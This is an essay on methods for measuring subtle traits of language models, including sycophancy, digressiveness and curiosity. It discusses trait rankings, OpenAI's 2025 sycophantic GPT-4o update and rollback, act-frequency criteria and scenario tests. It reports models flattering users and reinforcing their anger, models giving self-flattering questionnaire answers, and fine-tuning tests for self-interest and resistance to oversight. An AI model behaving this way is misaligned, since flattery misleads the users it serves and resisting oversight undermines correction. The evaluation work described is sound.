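Some of these models may still be sycophantic. "Sycophantic" is a criticism, so a model may avoid the word for the same reason that it gives questionnaire answers that make it look good. It can reject the word every time a tester offers it and yet side with users as readily as the models in the Stanford study did.

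The models disagreed most about traits in the middle of the list. For traits ranked 51st to 100th on average, the standard deviation of a trait's rank across models was 22.5, compared with 9.2 at the top of the list and 15.7 at the bottom. It was highest for *poetic* (36.8), *contemplative* (34.9), *simplistic* (34.4) and *playful* (31.1). If each model had ranked the traits at random, the standard deviation would have been about 42, so the models hardly agreed on where to rank *poetic*.

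Krishna and colleagues think a model's distinct personality lies in these middle traits. This is convincing for *poetic*, but less so for a trait with only average disagreement, because rankings tend to produce more disagreement in the middle anyway. A trait at the very top can only move down, while scores in the middle are so close that a few extra wins move a trait past many others. Each trait also appeared only about 142 times per model, so chance alone typically shifts a middling trait's win rate by about four percentage points.

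The paper's introduction associates a narrow spread of scores with less creative models, but its results associate it with more creative ones. The published score distributions fit the results, since GPT-5.1 has a wide spread and the lowest average score for creative traits, 757, where 1,000 is neutral. Under the usual Elo formula, a trait with that score would beat a neutral one about one time in five.

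The researchers also ran the tournament on GPT-4o and compared it with GPT-5.1. The table gives each model's rank for four traits, where 1 is the trait that wins most.

| Trait | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 9 | 1 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 |
| Poetic | 29 | 124 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 |

This is more informative than the questionnaire scores, on which GPT-4o and GPT-5 looked almost equally agreeable and extraverted. A fall of 95 places for *poetic* fits the complaints that GPT-4o's successors were colder. Yet the two full rankings correlate at 0.831, which is higher than the average for two models from different companies. A trait that moves d places in a list of n lowers Spearman's correlation by 6d² / (n(n² − 1)). For *poetic*, the largest change in the list, that comes to 6 × 95² / (144 × 20,735), or only about 0.018. A tester who read only the overall correlation would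 expect users to find the two models much the same.

All of these answers were also single replies to single prompts. Krishna and colleagues note that a model's personality may change during a conversation, which their design could not show.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after wrongly judging it good enough to replace the previous version. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began returning users to an earlier version.

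OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Besides safety tests, the company ran "offline" evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, including some for chat and personality. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Staff who knew the Model Spec well also talked to the model, in what the company calls a "vibe check".

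The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, which it later called the wrong decision.

A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because the test judged the model partly by the same kind of user ratings used to train it. The update had introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If people tend to approve of flattery, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

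Accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The New York Times article is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

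If those employees are right, the testers had already named the trait and lacked only a count of how often it appeared. For example, someone could have shown both versions a few hundred mediocre ideas and counted how often each version called them brilliant. If the testers had only a vague unease, as OpenAI says, it is easier to see why OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers.

Comparing a new version with the old one also misses any fault they share, because it measures only the change from one to the other. In the rollback, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them.

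Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. By August 2025 it had two, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. One used a fixed set of messages likely to draw a bad response, on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 (lower is better). The other measured sycophancy in real conversations from early A/B tests, where it fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The agreement between the two is reassuring because a developer can train a model to do well on a fixed set of prompts without changing how it treats users.

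When OpenAI launched a new version of ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, it added more tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*). These tests cover faults that people had already noticed, whereas a sycophancy test, for example, would not have found that ChatGPT was using goblins in its metaphors.

### What experienced readers notice

Many users do for themselves what OpenAI's expert testers did professionally. They try a model on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards, which *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) calls *vibe-testing*. Its survey covered 51 volunteers, nearly all technical people who used AI every day. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had met one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers were recruited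 on social media for a survey about testing models, so they are likely to care about testing, and the percentages are weak evidence about users in general.

Close reading is useful for finding subtle traits because it doesn't need a list of labels. A classifier with 11 personas can only assign those 11, but a reader can notice an odd metaphor, a question asked without a pause for the answer, or a habit of ending every reply with an offer. Someone who has used a model for months can also compare a new reply with hundreds of earlier conversations. Many of those conversations have several turns, and the persona classifier and the trait ranking hardly cover multi-turn conversations.

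A reader's impression is weak evidence, though. The reader usually knows which model is answering and may have read other people's complaints about it. Readers also remember striking answers better than dull ones. The GPT-4o episode is weaker support for relying on impressions than it seems, because it became known only after the testers turned out to be right. Nobody has published how often testers feel that something is off about an update that then causes no trouble.

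Two careful readers can also reach opposite verdicts because they ask for different things. Itzhak and colleagues tested this by rewriting coding problems to suit different types of user, such as beginners, and having LLM judges compare two models' answers from that user's point of view. In the comparisons made for a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o 9% of the time on the original problems and 94% of the time on the personalised versions. Rewriting the problems without personalising them left the figure at 8%. The judges worked from a profile of a beginner, and no real beginners took part. Still, changing how the user asks reversed the result, so a second reader who wants to check the first one's impression needs the actual prompts.

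It is easier to keep a model's name from biasing evaluators. When users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, compared it with GPT-4o in a double-blind test. Its 490 paid evaluators spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, or about 53 minutes on each, which left time for close reading.

A reader's impression of a trait is most useful as the start of a measurement. The reader should keep the conversations that prompted it and point to the passages responsible. The test has to count how often the trait appears in new conversations, because the reader already saw it in the original ones.

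### Signs that a test is too coarse

You can sometimes tell from the form of a result that it can't answer the question. How often a model digresses, for example, has to be expressed as a share of its turns or conversations, which can't be calculated from a persona label or a rank.

Similar results for every model are also a bad sign. All nine models in *Same Voice, Different Lab* ranked *sycophantic* near the bottom, so the ranking is of little use for choosing the least sycophantic of them. A test that every new version passes is likewise of little use for choosing between versions.

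A test may also have no category for the trait. The list of 144 words includes *focused*, *concise*, *verbose* and *spontaneous*, but no word that means digressive. As with the Big Five, the trait could show up only as small shifts in the scores for related traits.

When a test finds no difference between two models that users say are different, a blind sorting exercise can help settle whether they differ. A reader studies some labelled answers from both models, then gets 20 fresh pairs of answers, one from each model, and says which model wrote which. Someone guessing will get 15 or more pairs right about 2% of the time. If the reader does that well, the models do differ and the test missed it. If the reader does no better than chance, the difference may still be too rare to appear in 20 pairs, or may take several turns to show, so the exercise is worth repeating with whole conversations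 before concluding that users imagined the difference.

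## Turning a trait word into observable criteria

Two people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model is digressive because each defines the word differently. Before they can settle the question by counting passages, they must agree on what the tendency is, which acts are evidence for or against it, which similar acts to exclude, which turns to include, and what result would show that the trait is absent.

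### Traits as counts of acts

Psychologists have had the same problem with people. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, proposed that calling someone arrogant means that she has performed many arrogant acts over some period, compared with a norm. The acts may look nothing alike, as with their examples of dominance, which included forbidding someone to leave a room, giving unrequested advice and walking ahead of everybody else. On this view, a trait word summarises acts without explaining them. Saying that a model changed the subject because it is digressive doesn't explain the change, just as calling glass brittle doesn't explain why it shattered.

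To collect acts, Buss and Craik asked students to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people had done. Many students instead wrote general habits or adjectives such as "stubborn", and the researchers had to discard these or rephrase them as single events. A tester who lists "goes off on tangents" as a criterion for a model has likewise written a general habit rather than a single event.

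Panels then rated how well each of 100 acts exemplified the trait. For dominance, the average correlation between two raters was only .20, yet the averaged ratings of all 79 raters had a reliability of .95. This follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the average of n raters a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between two raters. Five raters with r = .20 would reach only .56. A tester who writes the criteria alone is therefore likely to measure their own idea of the trait.

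Jack Block objected in 1989 that counting acts reduces personality to what an observer can see. This matters less for a model, because *trait* here refers only to observable behavior. Counting acts was also hard for psychologists, who could rarely follow people around and often relied on what people remembered doing. But a transcript records every act a chatbot performs in a conversation.

A total still doesn't show how a behaviour is distributed across conversations. William Fleeson ran studies that repeatedly asked people about their behaviour during daily life. He found that each person had a very stable typical level of a trait, but acted at some other level most of the time, and concluded that a trait is best described as a distribution of momentary states. Suppose one model digresses once in every ten-turn conversation, while another stays on the subject in nine such conversations and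 digresses in every turn of the tenth. Both digress in 10% of turns, but their users would describe them very differently.

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda looked for order in this variation and proposed that a person's consistency lies partly in stable if–then patterns. One boy may lash out when other children tease him and go quiet when an adult scolds him, while another does the reverse, and both may have the same number of outbursts. Claude's sycophancy follows such a pattern too, since it was concentrated in conversations about relationships and spirituality. A tester who records only the total can't recover the pattern afterwards, so the criteria should require testers to note the situation in which each act occurred.

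### Writing the criteria

The description of the tendency should be one sentence that covers what the model does and when. For digressiveness, the sentence is "The model introduces a subject the user did not raise while the user's own subject is unfinished." It leaves out motives, such as showing off knowledge, because raters couldn't confirm them from a transcript. It also avoids verdicts such as "irrelevant", because raters might then count whatever they found annoying.

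The next step is to list the *indicators*, the observable acts that count as evidence of the trait, along with counter-indicators, which count against it. Several people should suggest them, preferably while reading transcripts. They can also get ideas by rewriting questionnaire statements as scenarios. A model that mentions a side issue but postpones it until it has finished the user's request gives stronger evidence of the trait than a model that never had a side issue to pursue.

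Until someone has checked that indicators and counter-indicators are opposites in practice, it is safer to report the two counts separately than to subtract one from the other. Buss and Craik compared the acts that 100 students reported with a scheme in which dominance is the exact opposite of submissiveness, gregariousness of aloofness, and agreeableness of quarrelsomeness. Under this scheme, each pair should have a correlation of −1, but the actual correlations were between −.11 and −.13. Some students may have reported more acts of every kind, which would hide a true opposition.

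Then the tester has to separate the trait from similar ones. In *Acts and dispositions*, a German replication, Angleitner and Demtröder (1988) found that many acts were highly typical of more than one trait. A long detour in an answer could be digression, verbosity or caution. The criteria need a rule for distinguishing the trait from each similar one, ideally with two nearly identical examples, only one of which shows the trait.

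Changing the conversation can sometimes show which trait an act reflects. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, use such a test to define intention. A model intends an outcome if it changes its response once the outcome is guaranteed anyway. For example, when a user reports a heart attack, the model tells them to call an ambulance, but if the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, the model suggests aspirin instead. Similarly, if a model asks when a tenancy began because it needs the date, it should stop asking once the user supplies the date. If it asks only to keep the user talking, it will probably ask something else instead.

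A rate also needs a denominator, the number of *eligible turns*, meaning the model's turns in which the indicator could have appeared. For digression, a reply to a user's goodbye is not eligible because there is no request left to digress from. Suppose a model digresses in 12 of 200 turns, but only 120 of them were eligible. Its rate is 10%, not 6%. Counting all turns would make a model look less digressive just because its users chat for longer after getting their answers.

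The tester should write down in advance what result would count against the trait. Otherwise, almost any result can seem to confirm it, since even a very focused model will wander occasionally. Counting acts makes this easier than a questionnaire or an Elo ranking does, because a count has a true zero. A rate near zero means the trait is practically absent, while a higher rate that matches those of comparable models means the trait is present but doesn't distinguish this model.

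### Curiosity as a worked case

Researchers have often measured curiosity by counting questions, but this includes questions like "Shall I go on?" that don't express curiosity. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) count a question as curious if it seeks to uncover or explore a gap in knowledge, an explanation, an assumption or an alternative. They claim nothing about a model's inner state. Their taxonomy draws on theories of curiosity and research into dialogue. The table illustrates it with an invented user who writes, "I'm thinking of opening a bakery."

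| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | Information gap | What do people nearby find hard to buy? |
| Curious | Causal | Why did the last bakery in the area close? |
| Curious | Exploratory | What other ways of selling bread could work? |
| Curious | Reflective | What makes you confident about the demand? |
| Curious | Perspective-taking | How might your family see this? |
| Curious | Counterfactual | What would you do if the rent doubled? |
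| Not curious | Context request | Which town should the plan cover? |
| Not curious | Clarification | By "opening", do you mean buying an existing shop? |
| Not curious | Task management | Do you want the plan as a table? |
| Not curious | Engagement | Would you like to hear more? |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | How much do you have in the bank? |
| Problematic | Leading | Isn't it obviously safer to keep your job? |

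The hardest boundary to draw is between an information gap and a context request, since both kinds of question seek information the model lacks. Under the paper's rule, a question counts as curious if the missing information matters to the user's own reasoning or decision, and as a context request if the model only needs it to carry out the task. The published instructions for the LLM judge describe the other five curious types but have no separate entry for information gaps, which are among the most common curious questions in the results, so the figures are least certain at this boundary.

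Borah and colleagues applied the taxonomy to four public collections of conversations. A program picked out every sentence in the assistant's replies that looked like a question. The judge, GPT-5-mini, then classified whether each one was really a question to the user, based on the user's previous message and the full reply. It rejected 16% to 33% of the candidates, depending on the collection, because they were something else, such as quiz items or lines of dialogue in a story. Without this step, a model that writes a lot of fiction would seem very curious.

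Human annotators agreed with the judge on whether a question was curious in 92% of cases. They agreed with one another in 80%, but only 20 questions went to more than one annotator, which is too few to show that the judge was more consistent than the annotators.

The abstract reports that curious questions made up 17–28% of all questions. The paper's counts give a different answer depending on the denominator:

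| Collection | Candidates | Real questions | Curious questions | Share of candidates | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 26% | 39% |
| OASST1 | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 24% | 28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 17% | 21% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 22% | 29% |

The last column is the better measure, because a character's line in a story gives the model no chance to show curiosity about its user. By that measure, curious questions are a minority in WildChat, but they are not rare. The OASST1 figure gives a rough human norm because volunteers wrote the assistant's side of those conversations, although they were answering different requests.

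The share of a model's questions that are curious describes what kind of questioner it is, but not how often it asks curious questions. In a hypothetical example, model A asks 50 questions in 1,000 turns, 25 of them curious, while model B asks 400 in the same number of turns, 100 of them curious. The share is 50% for A and 25% for B, but B asks curious questions four times as often. To test whether a model is curious, it is better to divide the number of curious questions by the number of turns in which one would have made sense.

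### What observed conversations can't settle

A third denominator leaves out problematic and unclear questions. By that measure, 54% of GPT-4's questions were curious, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 20% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Borah and colleagues rightly warn against treating these figures as a ranking. In WildChat, 70% of the assistant's questions were curious when the user had just made an argument, so a model may look curious because its users like to argue. To compare models, a tester has to give them the same conversations. The three models here are also several generations old.

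Instructions affect how often a model asks curious questions even more than the subject does. In a small pilot, GPT-5-mini answered 80 user messages that seemed to invite a curious question. It asked one in 1% of its answers when told to answer directly, 53% when told to ask if needed, and 84% when encouraged to be curious. Any reported rate for this trait therefore has to come with the system prompt used.

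Borah and colleagues also tested whether curious questions make users more curious. They paired each curious question with an ordinary one from the same model family, on the same broad topic and with the most similar earlier conversation possible, then compared the users' next messages. In the three collections with real chatbots, users expressed curiosity 10 to 14 percentage points more often after the curious questions. In OASST1, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

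However, the pairs were not very well matched. In WildChat, the replies containing curious questions were about 0.8 standard deviations longer, and a longer reply gives the user more to respond to. The association between curious questions and thoughtful replies was also strongest among users whose previous message had shown the most engagement, so their interest may have prompted both the model's question and their own next message. A separate analysis followed users for five turns and found no reliable difference at any turn. Borah and colleagues interpret a small rise at the fifth turn as a possible delayed effect, but its confidence interval also included zero. Only an experiment that randomly assigns curious and ordinary questions could establish whether curious questions cause more thoughtful replies.

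Whether people welcome curiosity is also a separate question. In a study with 50 participants, people usually preferred a direct answer over either kind of question, though they more often picked the curious question as the one that would keep them thinking. Of the 93 curious questions they judged, 18 met the researchers' standard for usefulness, 39 clearly failed it, and the rest were ambiguous. A definition that required usefulness would have excluded most of these questions, and a model that asked curious questions at bad times would have seemed to ask no curious questions.

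### Criteria from theory and traits from data

The categories in the curiosity taxonomy came from theory. They are easy to understand, but they may not match how models vary. For example, models that ask reflective questions might also tend to give warnings, and both behaviors might be part of one broader habit that the taxonomy doesn't include.

A data-driven search starts with a model's answers and derives the traits from them. In one study, researchers had Llama 3.1 8B hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated user, who combined one of 25 characters with one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation, Llama completed a 72-item questionnaire, choosing between two options for each item. Factor analysis of the answers produced four factors: Tone, Initiative, Didacticism and Epistemic Caution (TIDE).

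The factors have some support. Their internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was between .72 and .87, and they partly reappeared with other models. The researchers could also raise Initiative by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. But the adapter meant to lower Initiative worked less well, and both adapters lowered Epistemic Caution, so changing one factor can also change another.

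The factors also come from Llama's questionnaire answers rather than from counts of what it did in the 15 turns. Llama answered with the whole conversation in view, which may make its answers more accurate than they would be without one. But factor analysis can only group the items it receives, so if none of the 72 items concerns leaving a user's subject unfinished, digressiveness can't emerge as a factor, however often Llama digresses. Like the correlations that Kocielnik and colleagues found, the four factors describe variation within one model, not differences between models.

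Lu and colleagues started from a list of 240 trait words, such as *dramatic* and *acerbic*, rather than a questionnaire. They had a model write system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait. For each trait, they subtracted the average activations of the discouraged answers from those of the encouraged ones, then looked for the main dimensions along which the 240 results differed. People still had to supply the words. The method also favours obvious traits. The researchers kept a trait only if enough of its prompt pairs produced answers at least 50 points apart on a judge's 100-point scale, so a trait that shows in one sentence out of fifty would be unlikely to pass.

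When someone has already noticed a subtle trait, it makes sense to start with written criteria and check them against data. For example, the criteria for "digressive" might list four kinds of digression. If all four rise and fall together across situations, one score can represent them. If they don't, the word covers several habits, and the tester should report them separately.

### Whether a model can have a trait

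Some researchers think the word *trait* promises too much, however careful the criteria are. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, a position paper from March 2026, take six features that define a personality trait in people and review whether language models' answers to personality tests have them:

- *Internal factors.* Models' answers often form coherent patterns, but they may only reproduce patterns in the training text.
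- *Stability over time.* The few available studies conflict.
- *Consistency across situations.* Answers change with the wording, the assigned persona and the other party in the conversation.
- *Differences between individuals.* Most models share the same flattering profile.
- *Influence on behaviour.* The evidence is mixed.
- *Useful description.* Many questionnaire statements don't suit a chatbot.

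They conclude that models don't fully meet any of the six, so the tests don't measure anything equivalent to human personality.

One can accept all of this and still say that a model has a tendency to digress. Ward and colleagues had given a formal version of that position 17 months earlier. They write c for a context and r for the model's response to it. A *trait measure* m is any function that takes a list of such pairs and returns a score:

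m((c₁, r₁), …, (cₙ, rₙ)) = s

The trait is defined as a score s, such as "answers 80% of questions truthfully". A model has the trait *consistently*, on a given set of inputs, to the extent that repeated samples give scores close to s, as measured by their mean squared deviation from s. Suppose one model's digression rates in three batches of conversations are 4%, 5% and 6%, and another's are 0%, 0% and 15%. Both average 5%, but the mean squared deviation from 5% is about 0.7 for the first model and 50 for the second.

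The definition also covers change within a conversation. A trait is *stationary* if the distribution of scores stays the same throughout the conversation, and *reflective* if the model's scores mirror its earlier behaviour. To test this, Ward and colleagues gave models a conversation history with answers already filled in, some good and some bad. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers was about the same whatever the history contained. With ten mostly false answers in the history, its average truthfulness also changed little, but its truthfulness varied much more from sample to sample. When the history contained a longer run of false answers, GPT-4 began to mirror them. A tester who looked only at averages over short histories would have missed this effect. The experiments used older models and multiple-choice questions, so they show what tests based on the definition can detect rather than how current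 chatbots behave in open conversation.

The mathematical definition is too broad because it counts almost anything as a trait, even the share of replies that begin with a vowel. Written criteria therefore also have to give a reason to think that the score measures the tendency it is named after.

The two positions have common ground. Most of the evidence against the six features comes from questionnaires, and Zierahn and colleagues call for evaluations of what models do. They also suggest that models may have stable characteristics of their own, such as how strictly they follow instructions. Researchers also disagree about whether a human trait needs an internal cause. Buss and Craik left causes out of the definition, while Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014), in *Whole Trait Theory*, argue that a trait has both a descriptive and an explanatory part.

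The dispute matters in practice when someone uses a score to predict behaviour in new situations. A count covers only the conversations tested, and unless the cause of the behaviour is known, the only reason to expect a similar rate elsewhere is that it has already held across varied situations. If a model digresses in 1% of turns about tax and 30% of turns about history (illustrative figures), calling it "digressive" will mislead anyone who uses it for tax. The accurate description is an if–then pattern: if the topic is history rather than tax, the model digresses much more often. That is true whether or not the model has a personality.

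### A criteria sheet for digressiveness

The sheet below applies the procedure to the running example. Its thresholds are illustrative.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tendency | The model introduces a subject the user did not raise while the user's own is unfinished. |
| User's subject | What the user has asked for or said they want to discuss. A detail mentioned in passing doesn't count. |
| Unfinished | The model has not yet supplied everything the user asked for, and the user has not dropped the request. |
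| New subject | At least one full sentence about something else, which a reader could delete without making the answer less complete, accurate or safe. A metaphor doesn't count. |
| Indicators | The model (1) starts with a new subject before turning to the request; (2) interrupts its answer for a new subject and then returns; (3) interrupts its answer and doesn't return; or (4) asks the user about a new subject. |
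| Counter-indicators | The model (1) mentions a side issue but postpones it until the request is complete, or (2) returns without prompting to a request that it left unfinished earlier. |
| Eligible turns | All model turns that begin with a request unfinished. Leave out turns where the user has invited talk on any subject, where the model refuses the request, or where a length limit cuts off the reply. |
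| Score | Eligible turns with at least one indicator, divided by all eligible turns. Report counter-indicators separately. |
| Also record | The type of indicator, the user's subject, the turn number and the system prompt. |
| Trait absent | The tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. |

The rule about deletion settles many cases, but it would also count padding, which a reader could delete too. A passage counts only if a reader could delete it and it is about something other than the user's request. The next table lists the behaviors most easily confused with the trait, using the example of a user who wants help wording a complaint to a landlord about a broken boiler.

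| Look-alike | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Three paragraphs on how to phrase the opening line | Not a digression, because the subject is still the complaint |
| Necessary background | The legal deadline for repairs, which the letter should cite | Not a digression, because the letter would be weaker without it |
| Warning | A note that the boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide | Not a digression, because the answer would be less safe without it |
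| Clarifying question | "When did the boiler stop working?" | Not a digression, because the letter needs the date |
| Late addition | A history of tenancy law after the finished letter | Count separately, because the request is complete |
| Following the user | Advice on the deposit, after the user asks about it | Not a digression, because the user raised the subject |

Evaluators should count late additions separately because they are easy to confuse with digressions and some users will find them just as tiresome. If they went into the main score, a model that always finishes the job first would get the same score as one that keeps the user waiting.

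Suppose a tester collects 400 turns from a model, of which 340 are eligible. If 17 of the eligible turns contain at least one indicator, the rate is 5%. Dividing by all 400 turns would have given 4.25%. For another model, the tester finds no digressions in 300 eligible turns. A model that digressed independently in 1% of turns would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of producing the same result, so this result just meets the standard for absence. These figures are illustrative.

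Before the real count begins, at least two people should apply the sheet separately to the same few dozen turns and discuss every disagreement. Suppose the user mentions that the landlord restores old motorcycles, and the model writes two sentences about motorcycles before it drafts the letter. One reader may call this a digression and another may call it politeness. It counts as a digression under the sheet because the user mentioned the motorcycles only in passing and the letter doesn't need them. If the readers want to allow a friendly acknowledgement, they can raise the minimum length of a digression from one sentence to three, but they have to do so before the real count and apply the new rule to every model.

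## Choosing situations in which the trait can show

To separate models on a trait, a prompt has to invite the behaviour without requiring it. If the prompt is "What is the boiling point of water at sea level? Reply with the number only," no model will digress. If it is "Tell me something interesting," every model will bring up a subject of its own, and the criteria sheet rightly excludes such turns. All models therefore get the same score on either prompt.

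### Inviting a behaviour without requiring it

A useful prompt for testing digressiveness gives the model a real task and a possible tangent, like the boiler complaint that mentions the landlord's motorcycles in passing. On prompts like this, one model might digress 3% of the time and another 12% (illustrative figures).

A prompt's wording can also hide the requirement. A model that asks questions after reading "Ask me anything you need" is following an instruction, so its questions are weak evidence of curiosity. The pilot by Borah and colleagues showed how strongly such instructions affect the rate.

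Testers can find prompts that are too easy or too hard by piloting them on a few models. If the trait is rare, though, most prompts will produce no examples of it in a short pilot, so it makes more sense to drop whole groups of similar prompts than single ones. The prompts that separate the models best in the pilot do so partly by chance, so the real test needs new ones. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, piloting questions on seven kinds of misalignment. The clearest changes were in self-interest and resistance to oversight, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from these.

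Each of these questions came in six wordings. Kaplan counts each question, rather than each wording, as one piece of evidence, because answers to rewordings of the same question tend to agree. Similarly, sixty versions of the boiler complaint would show little about how a model handles a question on tax.

### Three formats for a prompt

A tester can have the model choose between listed answers, respond freely to a scenario that contains a choice, or carry out a request. The table shows each format applied to digressiveness.

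| Format | Example | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "A user wants a complaint letter and mentions his landlord's motorcycles. Do you (A) write the letter first or (B) discuss motorcycles first?" | What the model says it would do |
| Scenario with a free answer | "I'm helping a friend with a complaint letter and I've just remembered a great story about tenancy law. Should I tell it now or finish the letter?" | What the model advises someone else to do |
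| Ordinary request | "Help me word a complaint to my landlord. He's probably in the garage with his motorcycles again." | What the model does |

Forced-choice questions are easy to score, but their wording reveals the behaviour being tested and makes the better answer obvious. Nearly every model would pick that answer, including models that digress.

The scenario makes the purpose less obvious and still produces answers that a judge can sort easily. It works well for traits about advice, such as a tendency to recommend caution. It doesn't measure digressiveness, because a model can recommend finishing the letter and then add three paragraphs on the history of letter-writing.

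An ordinary request is the only one of the three situations in which the model can actually digress. It also takes the most work to evaluate, because most answers will contain no digression and someone has to read each one closely to check.

### How STAR turns a questionnaire into scenarios

The most thorough recent use of the middle format is STAR, a framework from Google Research and two universities. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used it to test 25 models on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. It works as follows:

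1. The researchers collected statements from published questionnaires and removed duplicates and fillers, which left 260. One was "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes."
2. They turned each statement into advice. The example became a recommendation that people who are upset with someone should try to see the matter from that person's side. They dropped statements that could not become advice, such as "I sweat when anxious," and kept 155.
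3. A language model wrote 16 scenarios for each statement. Each is a request for advice, at most four sentences long, that sets an action supporting the statement against one opposing it.
4. Three people checked every scenario. The researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted, out of 2,480.
5. The tested model answers each scenario 20 times in its own words. An LLM judge then decides which of the two actions each answer recommends, if either.

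The second step removes an ambiguity. Suppose a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. A model that "puts itself in another's shoes" might take the user's perspective and recommend sleep, or take the friend's and recommend helping. Once the statement specifies who should consider whom, only one of these recommendations supports it.

The human checks seem to have worked. When the researchers secretly paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, the checkers rejected 87% of them, compared with 8% in the normal process. The judge agreed with the researchers' labels on all 100 answers they reviewed, although a judge that errs 3% of the time would also get all 100 right about one time in twenty.

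Each scenario yields a *trait-positive rate* (TPR), the share of answers that recommend the action showing the trait. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. If a model recommends booking in 15 of 20 answers, its TPR for impulsiveness is 75%. Ten people also judged which action was better in each scenario, which gives a human TPR for comparison.

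Taubenfeld and colleagues define agreement as the larger of TPR and 1 − TPR, so it ranges from 50% for an even split to 100% when every answer is the same. Where people were evenly divided, agreement among a model's 20 answers still averaged more than 91%, compared with about 59% for 20 coin tosses. Different models also tended to choose the same side. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, agreement averaged at least 83%, compared with about 62% for ten coin tosses.

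Because of this consistency, a model with an average TPR of 60% for impulsiveness probably recommends the impulsive action almost every time in some scenarios and almost never in the others, rather than wavering in each one. Mischel and Shoda described similar if–then patterns in people. A tester would therefore learn little from asking the same question a twenty-first time, but could learn a lot from a new scenario.

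Scenarios on which people agree reveal less about a trait because they also test whether the model can recognise the sensible answer. In one scenario, all ten people would have waited before booking a trip to Iceland, but Grok 4 advised booking it. Where eight people in ten preferred the same action, the larger models chose it a little over 80% of the time, while models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did barely better than chance. A small model's impulsive advice may therefore reflect poor judgment rather than a tendency to take risks.

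For this reason, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios with less than 70% human agreement when they compared advice with self-reports. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast alone proves little, because the midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to a TPR of 50%. A more telling result is that the models' order on the self-reports often did not predict their order on the advice.

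### The cost of making a model commit

Every STAR scenario limits the answer to two sentences, requires it to recommend exactly one of the actions, and forbids recommending both or neither. In early trials without these rules, most models often replied that either option could work, so the judge had no recommendation to classify. Even with the rules, the judge couldn't identify a choice in 4% of the answers.

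Taubenfeld and colleagues defend the rules as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear answer. When they read unrestricted answers, they also found that noncommittal replies often lean one way, and that a user could draw this out. The defence is fair if the aim is to learn which way a model leans when pressed. But most users don't press, and for them the hedging is part of the model's character. A model that tells people to book the trip straight away could have the same TPR as one that discusses both sides nine times out of ten and says "book" only when forced to choose.

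The rules may also exaggerate the models' consistency. A model with a slight preference for one action has to state it as a firm recommendation, and 20 slight preferences in the same direction count as complete agreement. The 91% figure therefore describes answers given under these rules, and unrestricted answers may well be more mixed.

A two-sentence limit removes most of the evidence for traits that show in how a model answers, because it leaves hardly any room to digress, hedge or ask a follow-up question. A tester who needs a forced answer can run each scenario twice in separate conversations, once with the rules and once without, and report separately how often the model commits to an answer without being told to.

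### When the format changes

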